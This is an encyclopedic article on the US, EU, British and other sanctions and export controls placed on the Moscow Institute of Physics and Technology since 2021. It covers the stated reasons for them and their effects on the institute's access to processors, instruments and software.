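# Western sanctions on the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology after 2022

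## The institute and the measures imposed on it

The Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT, or MFTI in Russian), known to its students as Phystech, is a Russian state university that trains physicists, engineers and computer scientists, including many of the country's AI researchers. It dates from 1946, and its founders and first teachers included the physicists Pyotr Kapitsa and Lev Landau. The main campus is in Dolgoprudny, just north of Moscow. The institute also has an aeronautics faculty in the aviation town of Zhukovsky and several sites in Moscow. From about their third year, students split their time between the campus and a "base organisation", an outside institute or company where they study and work. Two graduates, Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov, shared the 2010 Nobel Prize in Physics for their work on graphene.

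Since November 2021 the United States, the European Union, Britain and at least six other governments have put MIPT on one or more of their restricted lists. These lists impose export controls, which cover equipment, software and technical know-how, or financial sanctions, which cover money and dealings. The main financial sanction is the asset freeze, a ban on dealing with a listed body's funds or making funds and economic resources available to it. For the first eight months the United States applied only export controls to MIPT, and its harsher measures came later.

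### The Military End-User List, November 2021

The restrictions began on 26 November 2021, ninety days before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. On that date the Bureau of Industry and Security, the branch of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, added MIPT to its Military End-User List (MEU List). The list names foreign bodies that the department judges to serve a military, and anyone who wants to send them certain specified items needs a licence first. The bureau made the change in a rule titled *Addition of Entities and Revision of Entries on the Entity List* (2021), which also put twenty-seven names from China, Japan, Pakistan and Singapore on a different list. MIPT was the rule's only Russian addition.

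The legal basis was section 744.21 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the American rules on exporting goods, software and technology with civilian and military uses. The EAR also apply to almost all other American-made products, down to laboratory glassware, though most of these need no licence for most destinations. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, decides by majority vote whom to add to the list. It listed MIPT for making military products for a military customer.

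The listing was narrow, requiring a licence only for items in one supplement to the regulations. The supplement covers particular kinds of electronics, computers, telecommunications equipment, sensors and similar goods, many of which a civilian buyer could get without any paperwork. Officials would review applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning that they expected to refuse but an applicant could try to persuade them otherwise. The only remaining exception was for certain US government shipments. Goods already on their way to a port on 26 November could continue to MIPT under the old terms. American glassware and other everyday supplies outside the supplement needed no new licence, and the measure did not restrict MIPT's money or stop American companies from paying it for research.

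### The Entity List, February 2022

The next American step took effect on 24 February 2022, the day of the invasion. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) moved forty-five Russian bodies, including MIPT, from the MEU List to the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign bodies to which exports need a licence, often for every item under the EAR. The text appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, only on 3 March, and MIPT's entry cites that later date, which is a likely source of confusion in chronologies. The restrictions on MIPT had begun on 26 November 2021, when it became the last of the forty-five to join the MEU List. Forty-three had joined in December 2020 and one in July 2021.

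MIPT's new entry covers all items subject to the EAR except food and medicine classed as EAR99, the residual class for goods that fit no specific control category, so the glassware now needs a licence too. A flat "policy of denial" replaces the old entry's presumption of denial, and no licence exceptions are available. Two rocket and space organisations on the same list kept an exception for certain US government business, and eight of the new entries exempt mass-market encryption products, which include a great deal of ordinary computing equipment, but MIPT received neither concession. Its entry is also marked "footnote 3", which extends the licence requirement to some goods made in other countries with American technology or tools.

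The requirement covers sales inside Russia as well as shipments into it, whether MIPT is the purchaser, the final user or an intermediate recipient. A Moscow dealer who passes an American instrument on to the university is therefore subject to it, even if enforcement there is unlikely.

The Bureau of Industry and Security made no new finding about MIPT when it transferred the institute from the MEU List. It gave two reasons for the transfer. The first was that the invasion had made bodies already known to support the Russian military a greater threat. The second was that the bureau had just widened its controls on Russian military users from the items in the old supplement to practically all items, so a list built around the supplement was no longer the right place for them. The bureau moved all the Russian entries off the MEU List together. MIPT was included because it was already on that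 list, along with the defence ministry, the foreign intelligence service and the makers of the Sukhoi and MiG fighters.

The rule also imposed new controls on all of Russia, which would have applied to MIPT even if it had not been listed. Exporters now needed a licence to send anyone in Russia anything in Categories 3 to 9 of the Commerce Control List, which cover electronics, computers, telecommunications, information security, sensors, lasers, navigation equipment, ships and aircraft. MIPT's listing therefore added no new licence requirement for items such as powerful processors or good lasers. It did extend the requirement to low-technology goods that the countrywide rule didn't cover. It also denied MIPT the countrywide rule's exceptions, such as the one for travellers' baggage, and its case-by-case review of items such as humanitarian supplies.

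### The European Union's Annex IV, 25 February 2022

The European Union acted a day later through Regulation 833/2014, which has contained its trade restrictions on Russia since July 2014. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/328* (2022) amended that regulation and rewrote its controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. MIPT is number 31 in Annex IV to the 2014 regulation. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) No 833/2014* (2025), which reissued the whole annex, gives the institute's listing date as 25 February 2022.

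Annex IV lists military end-users and bodies with commercial or other links to Russia's defence and security sector, so a listing does not by itself show that a body makes weapons. According to the summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, listed bodies face tighter export restrictions on dual-use goods and technology and on other advanced goods. The EU generally bans sending such items to Russia but allows licences for some civilian purposes. For a body in Annex IV, national authorities can grant a licence only in very narrow cases, chiefly an emergency that threatens health, safety or the environment. The annex does not freeze assets (Regulation 269/2014 does that), and unlike the American entry, it does not cover everyday goods.

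The EU may not have formed its view of MIPT independently in February 2022. Entries 10 to 36 in the annex are all dated 25 February 2022, and twenty-six of those twenty-seven names also appear among the forty-seven in the American rule of the day before, in almost the same order. The shared names include even a police forensic centre in Nizhny Novgorod, and the only name not in the American rule is a shipyard in Crimea. The United States and its allies openly acted together, and the EU appears to have adopted the American list more or less whole. The two listings should therefore probably not count as two independent judgements.

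### Britain's asset freeze, 4 May 2022

Earlier American and European measures had restricted the goods and technology MIPT could receive. The British listing of 4 May 2022, made under the Russia (Sanctions) (EU Exit) Regulations 2019, targeted its finances. The copy of the entry in *Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology*, from the Latvian company database Firmas.lv, gives the formal ground: MIPT benefits from or supports the Russian government by carrying on business as a body affiliated with it. Anyone bound by British law must not deal with MIPT's funds or make funds or economic resources available to it, directly or indirectly, without a licence. A British company that wanted to sponsor a chair at MIPT, or a university that owed it money, now faced a legal problem that export rules had not posed.

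*Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology*, an entry in another Latvian database, Lursoft, records that the government made the listing under an urgent procedure. This procedure lets a minister quickly follow an allied government's sanctions, but the listing lapses after 56 days unless a minister certifies that it also meets the ordinary legal test. A minister signed that certificate on 22 June, a week before the deadline. Lursoft also keeps a superseded version of the entry, labelled "historical" with a last active date of 24 June 2022, but that date does not mark a removal from the sanctions list.

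Britain has since added two measures to the entry. On 21 March 2023 it banned the provision of trust services to MIPT, which means setting up or running a trust for its benefit. Firmas.lv gives this as the date Britain added MIPT to its list, but that happened nearly a year earlier. On 9 April 2025 Britain imposed a director disqualification, according to OpenSanctions, a database of sanctions records from around the world. This bars MIPT from acting as a director of a British company, which a Russian state university was unlikely to do.

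The British entry also appears to give the wrong Russian tax number for MIPT. It has 5008000788, while the American, EU and Ukrainian lists and the Russian company register all have 5008006211. The registration number in the British entry is also wrong, since it has twelve digits and Russian registration numbers have thirteen. The English and Russian names leave no real doubt about the target, but a bank whose software matches on numbers alone could miss it.

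### The SDN List, 2 August 2022

The United States followed with its own financial sanctions three months later, when the State Department decided to put MIPT on the Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) List. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control keeps this list of persons whose assets are frozen and with whom Americans may not deal. The US Department of State's *Imposing Additional Costs on Russia for Its Continued War Against Ukraine* (2022), a fact sheet of 2 August 2022, announced the designation. The department's *Notice of 2022 Department of State Sanctions Actions* (2025) confirms the date and lists MIPT as the second entity designated that day, under section 1(a)(i) of Executive Order 14024, for operating in Russia's defence and related materiel sector. The notice, which the department sent to the Federal Register only in December 2025, records the 2022 decision and imposed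 no new sanctions.

Executive Order 14024 dates from April 2021, so it predates the invasion, as does the first export listing. The department used the same clause of the order on the same August day against the Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology, a younger research university near Moscow, but listed it under the technology sector and MIPT under defence.

The SDN listing is the broadest of the measures. It freezes all MIPT property that is in the United States or held by Americans anywhere, and whoever holds such property must report it to the Treasury. Americans may not provide funds, goods or services to MIPT, or receive any from it, unless a licence or an exemption applies. The freeze extends automatically to any company in which MIPT, alone or with other blocked persons, owns half or more. The Entity List restrictions depend on what an exporter is shipping and whether the EAR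 covers it, but the SDN listing bans the dealing itself, so it also covers a consultancy contract or a tuition payment that involves no controlled item.

The SDN listing applies alongside the Entity List entry, so an American who wants to send MIPT an oscilloscope has to comply with the rules of both the Treasury and the Commerce Department. The SDN ban on dealings covers Americans and business that touches the United States, so it does not bind a foreign company whose transaction has no American link. The export rules apply to American goods and technology wherever they go.

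### Other governments

OpenSanctions has entries for MIPT from Canada, Switzerland, Japan, New Zealand, Ukraine and Taiwan, but no listing dates for them. They vary in kind.

Canada listed MIPT under its Special Economic Measures Act. The institute appears to be item 150 in Part 2 of Schedule 1 to the Russia regulations, judging by the record number in another copy of the file at OpenSanctions. A Schedule 1 listing is Canada's equivalent of an asset freeze, and generally bans dealing in the listed body's property or supplying it with goods. New Zealand listed MIPT as entity number 47 under the Russia Sanctions Act 2022. Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council listed it under the country's general sanctions law. Switzerland listed it under its measures on the situation in Ukraine and last changed the entry on 16 August 2023.

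Japan names MIPT on two lists: the finance ministry's sanctions list, which freezes assets, and the September 2025 edition of the trade ministry's list of Russian bodies subject to export restrictions. The finance ministry calls it the "Federal State Institution of Higher Vocational Education Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology", exactly as the American SDN List does. The shared wording suggests, but does not prove, that Japan copied the American designation and therefore acted after August 2022. Taiwan lists MIPT under its export controls. The US defence department includes MIPT on its list of foreign institutions whose partners may lose the department's research funding. This is a condition on American grants and does not freeze assets.

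### Amendments and current status

| Date | Authority | List | Effect | Latest dated record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 Nov 2021 | US Commerce Department | MEU List | Licence for specified items; presumption of denial | Replaced on 24 Feb 2022 |
| 24 Feb 2022 | US Commerce Department | Entity List | Licence for all items under the EAR except EAR99 food and medicine; policy of denial | Base, 28 Apr 2026 |
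| 25 Feb 2022 | European Union | Annex IV, Regulation 833/2014 | Near-total ban on dual-use and advanced technology | OpenSanctions, Jan 2026 |
| 4 May 2022 | United Kingdom | UK sanctions list | Asset freeze; trust services ban (2023); director disqualification (2025) | Firmas.lv, Mar 2026 |
| 2 Aug 2022 | US State Department and Treasury | SDN List | Asset freeze and ban on dealings | Base, 28 Apr 2026 |
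| No date in OpenSanctions | Canada | Special Economic Measures Act | Asset freeze and ban on dealings | OpenSanctions, Jan 2026 |
| No date in OpenSanctions | Japan | Finance ministry and trade ministry lists | Asset freeze; export restrictions | OpenSanctions, Jan 2026 |
| No date in OpenSanctions | Switzerland, New Zealand, Ukraine | National sanctions lists | Sanctions under each country's own law | OpenSanctions, Jan 2026 |
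| No date in OpenSanctions | Taiwan | High-technology export control list | Export restrictions | OpenSanctions, Jan 2026 |

In the most recent of these records, every entry was still in place except the first, which had been replaced by a stricter one. For the two American lists, the evidence runs to 28 April 2026 and comes from two pages of a screening service, Base's *Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology* and Base's *Federal State Institution of Higher Vocational Education*. For the others, it ends between January and March. None of the records indicates a removal, and the remaining listings are probably still in force in December 2026, but records from the spring cannot confirm this. A company planning a transaction would have to check the official lists on the day.

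The amendments so far have all added restrictions or made the listings more precise. Besides the British additions, they include the EU's reissue of Annex IV in May 2025, which kept MIPT's number and listing date but added a tax number, a website and six addresses. The addresses include the Zhukovsky faculty and a department of applied physics in south-west Moscow, so a supplier can no longer easily claim that it did not recognise the customer.

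Governments were still adding to their sanctions lists in 2026. Global Affairs Canada (2026) announced fifty-four more entities on 19 February, including the AI Alliance Russia and the Kapitsa physics institute in Moscow. In the United States, the committee that decides on Entity List changes can add a body by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

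## Why MIPT was listed: military work, state ties and the rectors' statement

Governments have published two main reasons for restricting MIPT. American officials accused it of working for the Russian military, and British officials listed it as a body affiliated with the Russian state. People who discuss the sanctions often add that MIPT's leaders backed the invasion of Ukraine in a statement by Russian university heads on 4 March 2022. These charges need different evidence, because a state university may do no weapons work and a rector's signature on a political statement is weak evidence of what the university's laboratories do.

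### Military work

The American case against MIPT began with one sentence in *Commerce Lists Entities Involved in the Support of PRC Military Quantum Computing*, a US Department of Commerce press release on the November 2021 listings. The release gives the reason for adding MIPT as "its production of military products for a military end-user", but names no product or customer. It gives more detail about eight Chinese companies, which it links to quantum computing for countering stealth technology and submarines and for breaking encryption. The sentence on MIPT is not enough to check the claim, but it shows that the department alleged production and not just teaching.

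The US Department of State gave much more detailed reasons when it put MIPT on the SDN List in August 2022. It said that MIPT had developed drones for the Russian military, for use in direct contact with enemy forces, and had won a defence ministry award for technology that served the armed forces. The department also said that MIPT had worked with a leading fighter aircraft developer on a "visualization system" and had a laboratory that supported the military space sector. According to the department, MIPT had done research with a defence research organisation, belonged to a consortium that trains specialists for the arms industry, and promoted its work as defence and security research.

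The drones are the most serious item, because a university that designs drones for troops to use against an enemy is itself developing military equipment, whatever its graduates go on to do. The visualization system is harder to judge, since the phrase could cover anything from a cockpit display to software for viewing a design. The department published no dates, model names or documents for any of these claims, and it didn't identify the laboratory or the aircraft company. The award and the publicity were presumably public in Russia, so the department is less likely to be mistaken about them. The other claims rest on the government's own explanation of its decision.

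The legal test was also easy to meet. The department used a clause of Executive Order 14024 that required only that MIPT be "operating or having operated" in Russia's defence sector. A single finished project might satisfy that wording, and the department did not have to show that anything from MIPT had reached the battlefield.

Still, the department did not apply the defence label to every institute with ties to the arms industry. On the same day, it sanctioned the Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology (Skoltech) under the technology sector, describing its defence links as "additional information". Contributors to Skoltech's endowment included manufacturers of tanks, missiles and combat aircraft, and its partnership with the tank maker Uralvagonzavod was part of a group of projects that included composite materials for tanks. The department listed the Mints Radiotechnical Institute,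 which works on air defence systems, under defence with MIPT. Officials apparently thought they had a stronger military case against MIPT than against Skoltech, but they did not publish the evidence needed to compare the two.

The European Union's listing adds little to this case, since the EU probably took MIPT's name from the American list.

MIPT does a large amount of research as well as teaching. Its annual report, *Годовой отчет МФТИ 2024*, shows that it took in more than 5 billion roubles for applied research and development in 2024, against 2.5 billion for basic research. It is unknown how much of the applied work was military, and the total may include a good deal of civilian engineering. The figures also date from two years after the American decisions.

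### The base organisations and the training of arms engineers

MIPT had close ties to military projects from the start and was also one of the Soviet Union's leading centres of basic science. When the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa wrote to Stalin in 1946 to argue for a new kind of university, the country's defence was part of his argument. The Soviet Union needed people who could work where science met engineering, above all for its nuclear and space programmes, according to Meduza's *Military research has isolated one of Russia’s leading technical universities internationally* (2026), a history and profile by the publication T-invariant.

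Kapitsa wanted students to learn by doing real research, which they do at the base organisations. A student becomes, in effect, a part-time employee of the base, which also teaches its own courses and sets its own exams. In the last two years, the student spends four or five days a week there and only one at MIPT. Students write their thesis on their work at the base, and a committee from both MIPT and the base examines it.

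MIPT had 103 base organisations in 2005. Most were research institutes, usually belonging to the Russian Academy of Sciences, including centres of pure mathematics and theoretical physics. Companies that have acted as bases include Almaz-Antey, which the State Department identifies as the manufacturer of Russia's surface-to-air missile systems, and the rocket maker Energia. Others are the search company Yandex, the supermarket group X5 and the American chipmaker Intel. A student might therefore spend most of the week at a missile company or working on web search. Arms work can be part of an MIPT degree, but it is unclear how common this is because there is no count of how many students go to each kind of base.

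Other ties are more direct. BlackSeaNews' *Четверть ученых попавшего под санкции МФТИ уехала за границу*, a summary of T-invariant's reporting, says that MIPT regularly signed cooperation agreements with defence ministry bodies and large arms companies. It also says that the Russian authorities set up a military training centre at the institute in 2019. The centre is weak evidence of weapons work, because many civilian universities in Russia have one to prepare students for service as officers or reservists alongside an ordinary degree. The agreements matter more, but how much depends on what the parties agreed to do, which the summary does not specify.

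The American definition of a military end user, in section 744.21 of the EAR, covers armed forces, police and intelligence services, as well as any body whose activities are intended to support military end uses. Those uses include developing and producing military items, so a university that trains engineers for arms makers may fall under the definition even if it does not build weapons itself.

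Whether teaching alone meets the definition is a matter of interpretation. Almost every good engineering school has graduates who join arms companies, and a definition that covered all of those schools would be useless for deciding which ones may receive equipment such as oscilloscopes. MIPT goes further by placing students inside the companies before they graduate and giving them academic credit for the work. That gives exporters a fair reason to worry about where equipment and know-how might end up. Training alone would be a weak basis for the listing, but the Commerce Department's stated reason was production, and the State Department mentioned training only as one item in a longer list.

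Russia's first public reply, from Anatoly Antonov, its ambassador in Washington, focused on MIPT's role in training specialists. He responded on 24 November 2021, the day the Commerce Department released its decision and two days before the decision's official date. The Russian state news agency Sputnik carried his statement in *US Claims About Moscow Institute Being Military End User* (2021). Antonov said that claims that MIPT was a military end user "do not hold water" and complained that "no facts were presented to us". He said it was no secret that MIPT trained specialists, including some who joined the arms industry, and that one could only guess how this threatened American security.

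The complaint about facts was reasonable, because the department's public explanation was only one sentence long. But the point about training answered a charge the department had not made. At least in Sputnik's report, Antonov said nothing about what MIPT's own laboratories produced for the military.

MIPT's reply was milder. Its rector, Dmitry Livanov, said that the institute was "surprised" by the decision, according to *MIPT hopes to continue cooperation with US institutions*, a report by TASS, another Russian state agency. He hoped that the restrictions would not affect academic work with American universities and research institutes. In the remarks that TASS published, he did not mention military work. His silence is hardly an admission, since he had reason to be tactful if he hoped to keep his American partners, and if MIPT had defence contracts, he might not have been free to discuss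 them.

After the sanctions of August 2022, Skoltech's president, Alexander Kuleshov (2022), made a broader objection in *President's address*. He told colleagues that Skoltech did no secret research for the military. He argued that the real purpose of such measures was "exhausting the intellectual potential of Russia", which made a listing a kind of compliment to the quality of an institute's research. He also wrote that the same thing had happened to MIPT eight months earlier. This was not quite right, because MIPT's listing in November 2021 was a narrow export control, and the State Department had put both institutes on the SDN List in the same announcement the day before he wrote.

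Kuleshov had a point about the campaign's breadth. The State Department said it was designating more high-technology bodies to isolate Russia's technology sector and limit its contribution to the war. Many of the companies it named that day make semiconductors and other electronics with both civilian and military uses. TASS quoted Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, describing the targets more narrowly, as including "some of Russia's most important defense-related research and development institutions".

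A policy of weakening an enemy's technology sector will certainly reduce that enemy's scientific capacity, whatever officials intend. But Kuleshov's argument explains the listing of MIPT less well than that of Skoltech. The department accused MIPT of specific military projects, and Kuleshov's denial of secret research covered only his own institute. The Commerce Department had also listed MIPT before the invasion. MIPT was the only Russian body in that round, so the listing looks more like a decision about one institute than part of a campaign against Russian science.

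### State ties

Britain's reason for listing MIPT is easier to verify than the American ones but less informative. According to Lursoft's copy of the entry, Britain listed MIPT for "carrying on business as a Government of Russia-affiliated entity". This reason does not mention drones, laboratories or the armed forces, and a minister could rely on it without proving that MIPT had ever worked on a weapon.

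MIPT fits the description. It is a state university under the Ministry of Science and Higher Education, and its rector, Livanov, is a former education and science minister. But the same reasoning would cover practically every state university in Russia, including those that teach music or agriculture, so it explains why Britain could legally list MIPT but not why it chose MIPT in particular. British officials may well have had the military allegations in mind, since the United States had published its allegations five months earlier, but they did not include them in the stated reason.

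The paperwork for the urgent procedure contains no additional finding about what MIPT does. To use that procedure, the minister had to cite a comparable foreign measure, and chose the EU's asset-freeze legislation. The EU listed MIPT under different legislation, the trade restrictions in Regulation 833/2014. The entry does not explain why the minister cited the asset-freeze legislation instead.

The United States could have sanctioned MIPT on a similar ground, because another clause of Executive Order 14024 covers bodies that the Russian government owns or controls, or that act on its behalf. The State Department used that clause on 2 August 2022 against GTLK, a state-owned company that leases railway cars, ships and aircraft. For MIPT, it chose the clause on the defence sector instead, which was a stronger accusation than state ownership.

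### The rectors' statement

The Russian Union of Rectors, the national association of university heads, issued the rectors' statement on 4 March 2022. The Norwegian newspaper Khrono published an English translation (Russian Rectors' Conference, 2022). The signatories endorsed what they called Russia's decision to end the confrontation between Ukraine and the Donbas, Ukraine's eastern industrial region, and to "demilitarise" and "denazify" Ukraine. They urged support for the country, its army and President Vladimir Putin. They also described universities as supports of the state, with a duty to instil patriotism in the young.

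The heads of 304 institutions signed the rectors' statement. The union represented more than 700 rectors and university presidents, according to Times Higher Education's *Russian rectors’ union echoes Kremlin propaganda on Ukraine* (2022), so apparently fewer than half signed.

Nikolay Kudryavtsev, MIPT's president and former rector, was one of the signatories. He was a vice-president of the union, and his name is near the top of the list in two separate translations. It is less certain that Livanov signed. The translation from Khrono includes him as rector of MIPT. ICA-Europe's *Support by the Russian Union of Rectors (RUR) for the Russian Invasion* translates what appears to be a later list with many additional signatories, and his name is missing from its alphabetical place. He may have withdrawn his name, but a copying error is also possible, because the ICA-Europe page prints its first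 few dozen names twice. The union has since removed the original from its website. It is safest to say only that an early list named Livanov as a signatory.

The rectors signed under some pressure, though how much is hard to measure. Two days before the statement, the union's council held an extended meeting at Moscow State University. Voronezh State University (2022) reported that the speakers included Valery Falkov, the science and higher education minister, and Igor Shchegolev, a presidential envoy and member of Russia's Security Council. Falkov's ministry has authority over MIPT and many of the other universities. On the day of the statement, Vladimir Putin signed a law that made it a crime to spread "false information" about the armed forces.

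The union's council also adopted a milder text at the time of that meeting. In it, the Russian Union of Rectors (2022) accepted the official account of the war, calling the invasion a "difficult but forced decision", but focused more on getting through the period with dignity and academic ethics. The later statement was much more militant. None of this proves that officials ordered anyone to sign, and the number of heads who apparently did not sign suggests that refusal was possible. Refusing may have been harder for Kudryavtsev, a vice-president of the union, than for the head of a small provincial college.

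A rector's signature did not show what staff and students thought, either. On 28 February, TrV-science published *Open letter of Russian mathematicians against the war in Ukraine* (2022), in which mathematicians working in Russia protested against the invasion. Censorship later forced the newspaper to take it down. Students, teachers and graduates of Moscow State University publicly asked their rector, Viktor Sadovnichy, to withdraw his signature. Neither appeal was specific to MIPT, but both show that academics and students in the same system dissented openly in the first weeks of the war.

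Foreign universities reacted quickly. Rik van de Walle, the rector of Ghent University, told Times Higher Education that he could not believe all the signatories were sincere, but that their position had to lead to suspending cooperation. On 7 March the European University Association suspended twelve Russian members whose heads had signed; it is unclear whether MIPT was among them. France's association of universities cut ties with the rectors' union. Lviv University, in western Ukraine, asked its partners to end all academic contact with Russian institutions and to pass the list of signatories to their governments for individual sanctions.

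Academic boycotts are separate from government sanctions, however, and the rectors' statement came too late to be a reason for the earliest listings. The American export controls and the EU listing were in place by 25 February, and the statement followed on 4 March. *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security's official text of the American measure of 24 February, came out on 3 March and gives the invasion itself as the reason.

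Britain's asset freeze and the American SDN listing came after the rectors' statement, so whether it contributed to them has to be judged from the official reasons. Neither country's reasons mention the statement. The British reference to "supporting" the Russian government could be read as an allusion to it, but the text specifies that the support consisted of doing business as an affiliated body. On the day the United States sanctioned MIPT, it also sanctioned Skoltech, whose head, Kuleshov, is not on the list of signatories published by Khrono. It did not sanction Moscow State University that day, although its rector was the first to sign.

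The United States, the EU and Britain did not give the rectors' statement as a legal ground for any of their measures, but it may have made it politically easier to list MIPT, or harder for anyone abroad to defend the institute. For countries such as Canada and Ukraine, the listing dates and detailed reasons are too unclear to tell whether the statement was a ground.

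## Access to hardware and software

An MIPT laboratory may be unable to get a processor or a microscope because of MIPT's own listings, export controls on all of Russia, or a manufacturer's decision to leave the country. Often all three apply to the same purchase. Five possible purchases, examined under American law, show where the listings had a separate effect.

### A processor, a server and an instrument

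In the simplest case, MIPT orders an American-made AI processor, a chip for training and running AI models, directly from the manufacturer. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply because the chip is American. The manufacturer needs a licence under both the countrywide controls and MIPT's Entity List entry, and officials can be expected to refuse it. Since MIPT was added to the Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list in August 2022, an American company also needs the Treasury's permission to sell it anything. An American bank that receives MIPT's payment has to freeze the money.

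Many such chips are made in Taiwan, however, and servers are often assembled elsewhere in Asia. The United States controls many of these products through the foreign direct product rule, which extends the EAR to some goods made abroad with American technology or tools. According to the think tank CNAS (2022), an earlier version of the rule restricted sales to the Chinese company Huawei of chips made with American manufacturing equipment or design software, which meant virtually all chips in the world.

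The US Bureau of Industry and Security created two Russian versions of its foreign direct product rule on 24 February 2022. The countrywide version covers a foreign product if it is the direct product of American technology or software in Categories 3 to 9 of the Commerce Control List, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is such a product. This version applies only if the exporter knows that the product is going to Russia or into something made there, and it exempts products in the residual class EAR99. The bureau expected it to generate 2,000 licence applications a year, compared with 350 for its new controls on Categories 3 to 9.

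The stricter version of the foreign direct product rule applies to bodies marked "footnote 3" on the Entity List, including MIPT. It covers products made abroad with American technology from any category of the control list, including EAR99 products other than food and medicine. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, it applies when a footnote 3 body is a party to the transaction or when the exporter knows that the product will go into equipment that such a body has ordered. The law firm ArentFox Schiff warned in *Foreign Direct Product Rules* that "everybody has to worry about this rule" unless they are sure they are not selling to a footnote 3 body, even very indirectly.

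If a company outside the United States assembles a server for MIPT on a production line that depends on equipment derived from controlled American technology, the server falls under the EAR and the company needs a licence. If the production line does not depend on such equipment, the chips may still be covered, and a chip supplier who knows that MIPT ordered the server would then need a licence to deliver them to the assembler. The server also falls under the EAR if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value.

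Neither version of the rule applies to exports from countries that have promised similar controls. The first such countries were the EU members, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and Britain. A German server maker would therefore mainly need to follow EU law, under which MIPT's listing in Annex IV makes a licence nearly impossible to get.

A server maker not bound by the SDN ban may still have trouble getting paid, because a payment in dollars normally passes through an American bank, which would have to stop it. Banks elsewhere also have reason to be careful, because Executive Order 14114 of December 2023 allowed the US Treasury to penalise them for significant transactions involving Russia's military-industrial base. That base includes organisations on the SDN List for work in the defence sector, such as MIPT.

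A reseller outside the United States needs a licence to sell an American measuring instrument to MIPT, even if the manufacturer sold it to the reseller lawfully, because the instrument remains subject to the US Export Administration Regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires a licence for foreign-made instruments, including simple voltmeters, if they meet the conditions of the stricter foreign direct product rule.

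American officials have little direct power over a small reseller abroad, but they can restrict its supplies. In August 2024 they added entities to the Entity List, including sixty-three in Russia and forty-two in China, for sending American goods to Russia or for similar conduct, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls Tightened to Prevent Circumvention*. That month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Sanctions Against Russia and Belarus* (2024) extended the stricter foreign direct product rule to listed procurement bodies. Because of the SDN listing, the United States can also sanction a reseller for giving material support to a blocked body, even if no American took part in the sale.

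### Paid software and open-source code

The EAR applies to paid American software much as it does to machines. Sending a program to Russia is an export, as is each later update, and for MIPT both need an export licence that officials will almost certainly refuse. Programs that MIPT bought before the restrictions may still run, but without security fixes, and some stop working when they cannot renew their activation. The SDN listing also bars American vendors from accepting renewal fees or answering support requests, even for free, because support counts as a service.

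Of the five cases, MIPT has kept most of its access only to published open-source code. The US Export Administration Regulations generally do not cover software that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction, so MIPT needs no licence to download it, although some encryption code has to meet extra conditions. American sanctions law also exempts existing "informational materials", which probably protects a developer who only leaves code on a public website. The exemption does not cover paid support or work done specially for MIPT.

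In October 2024 the Linux kernel project removed about a dozen Russian developers from its list of maintainers, citing "compliance requirements". A senior developer explained that people whose employers were on the SDN List could not be listed as maintainers. An MIPT programmer could still download and use Linux, but might have trouble becoming a maintainer.

### What an unlisted university would have lost

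Countrywide controls would have imposed many of these restrictions on MIPT anyway. The controls expanded after February 2022, and by late 2025 they covered every item on the Commerce Control List, as well as luxury goods and long lists of industrial products, according to Mondaq's *Current State of US Export Controls* (2025). Since May 2023 those lists have included the entire customs chapters for machinery, electrical equipment and measuring instruments. The section of the EAR that contains the main countrywide controls originally had three licence requirements, and the version in eCFR's *Sanctions against Russia and Belarus*, as amended to July 2026, has eight.

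| Purchase | MIPT | Russian state university on no list |
|---|---|---|
| American AI processor | Commerce licence and Treasury permission; refusal expected | Commerce licence; refusal expected |
| Server built abroad | Licence if American technology, tools or enough American parts are involved | Usually the same, since most computers are on the control list |
| American instrument from a reseller | Licence for every instrument | Licence for advanced instruments from 2022 and nearly all others from 2023 |
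| Paid American software | Licence for every program and update; no support | Licence for controlled programs and, since September 2024, some business and design software |
| Published open-source code | No licence | No licence |

MIPT's listings have made little difference to its access to AI processors and servers since February 2022. They matter more for payments, and for everyday goods and ordinary software, such as a simple statistics package, that an unlisted university could still lawfully buy from a willing seller.

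The countrywide rules of 2022 made an exception for software updates to civilian users, but only for the Russian subsidiaries and joint ventures of companies from the United States and certain partner countries. An ordinary Russian university could not use it. In September 2024 the United States also began to require licences for certain software that runs computer-controlled machine tools, to keep updates from reaching machines in Russia.

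The effect of MIPT's own listing is easiest to isolate in the ninety days between November 2021 and the invasion, when MIPT was on the MEU List but most Russian universities could still buy the same electronics and computers. An order that an American supplier cancelled in those weeks would be much better evidence of the listing's effect than one cancelled in March 2022, when the supplier might have had several reasons.

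Sigma-Aldrich, Merck, Thermo Fisher, Eppendorf and other suppliers of reagents and laboratory materials stopped operating in Russia in February and March 2022, according to *Chinese Plastics, Turkish Middlemen*, an article by the chemist Alexander Chizhov in T-invariant. Makers of analytical instruments, including Agilent, Bruker and JEOL, left between March and June and stopped servicing the machines they had already sold.

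These withdrawals went further than the law required at the time, since the early rules left many civilian sales legal. But the companies were under some pressure to leave. Chizhov says the reagent suppliers acted under threat of sanctions, and a company that expected more restrictions might sensibly leave before they arrived. Russian universities that were not on any sanctions list lost the same suppliers and repair services as MIPT.

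### Laboratories since 2022

It is not known how many AI processors, servers, instruments and software licences MIPT has bought or gone without since 2022. This cannot be inferred from the legal bans, because a laboratory may already have had what it needed or found another supplier. Purchase records with dates and quantities would be better evidence, but a purchase's absence from Russia's public procurement register would prove little, because the government has let sanctioned buyers withhold information from the register since March 2022.

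There is better evidence on Russian laboratories in general than on MIPT. Chizhov quotes anonymous staff at institutes of the Russian Academy of Sciences and the representative of a small technology business, but does not mention MIPT. Their accounts are anecdotes from chemistry and biochemistry, so they show what problems a laboratory may face but not how common those problems are.

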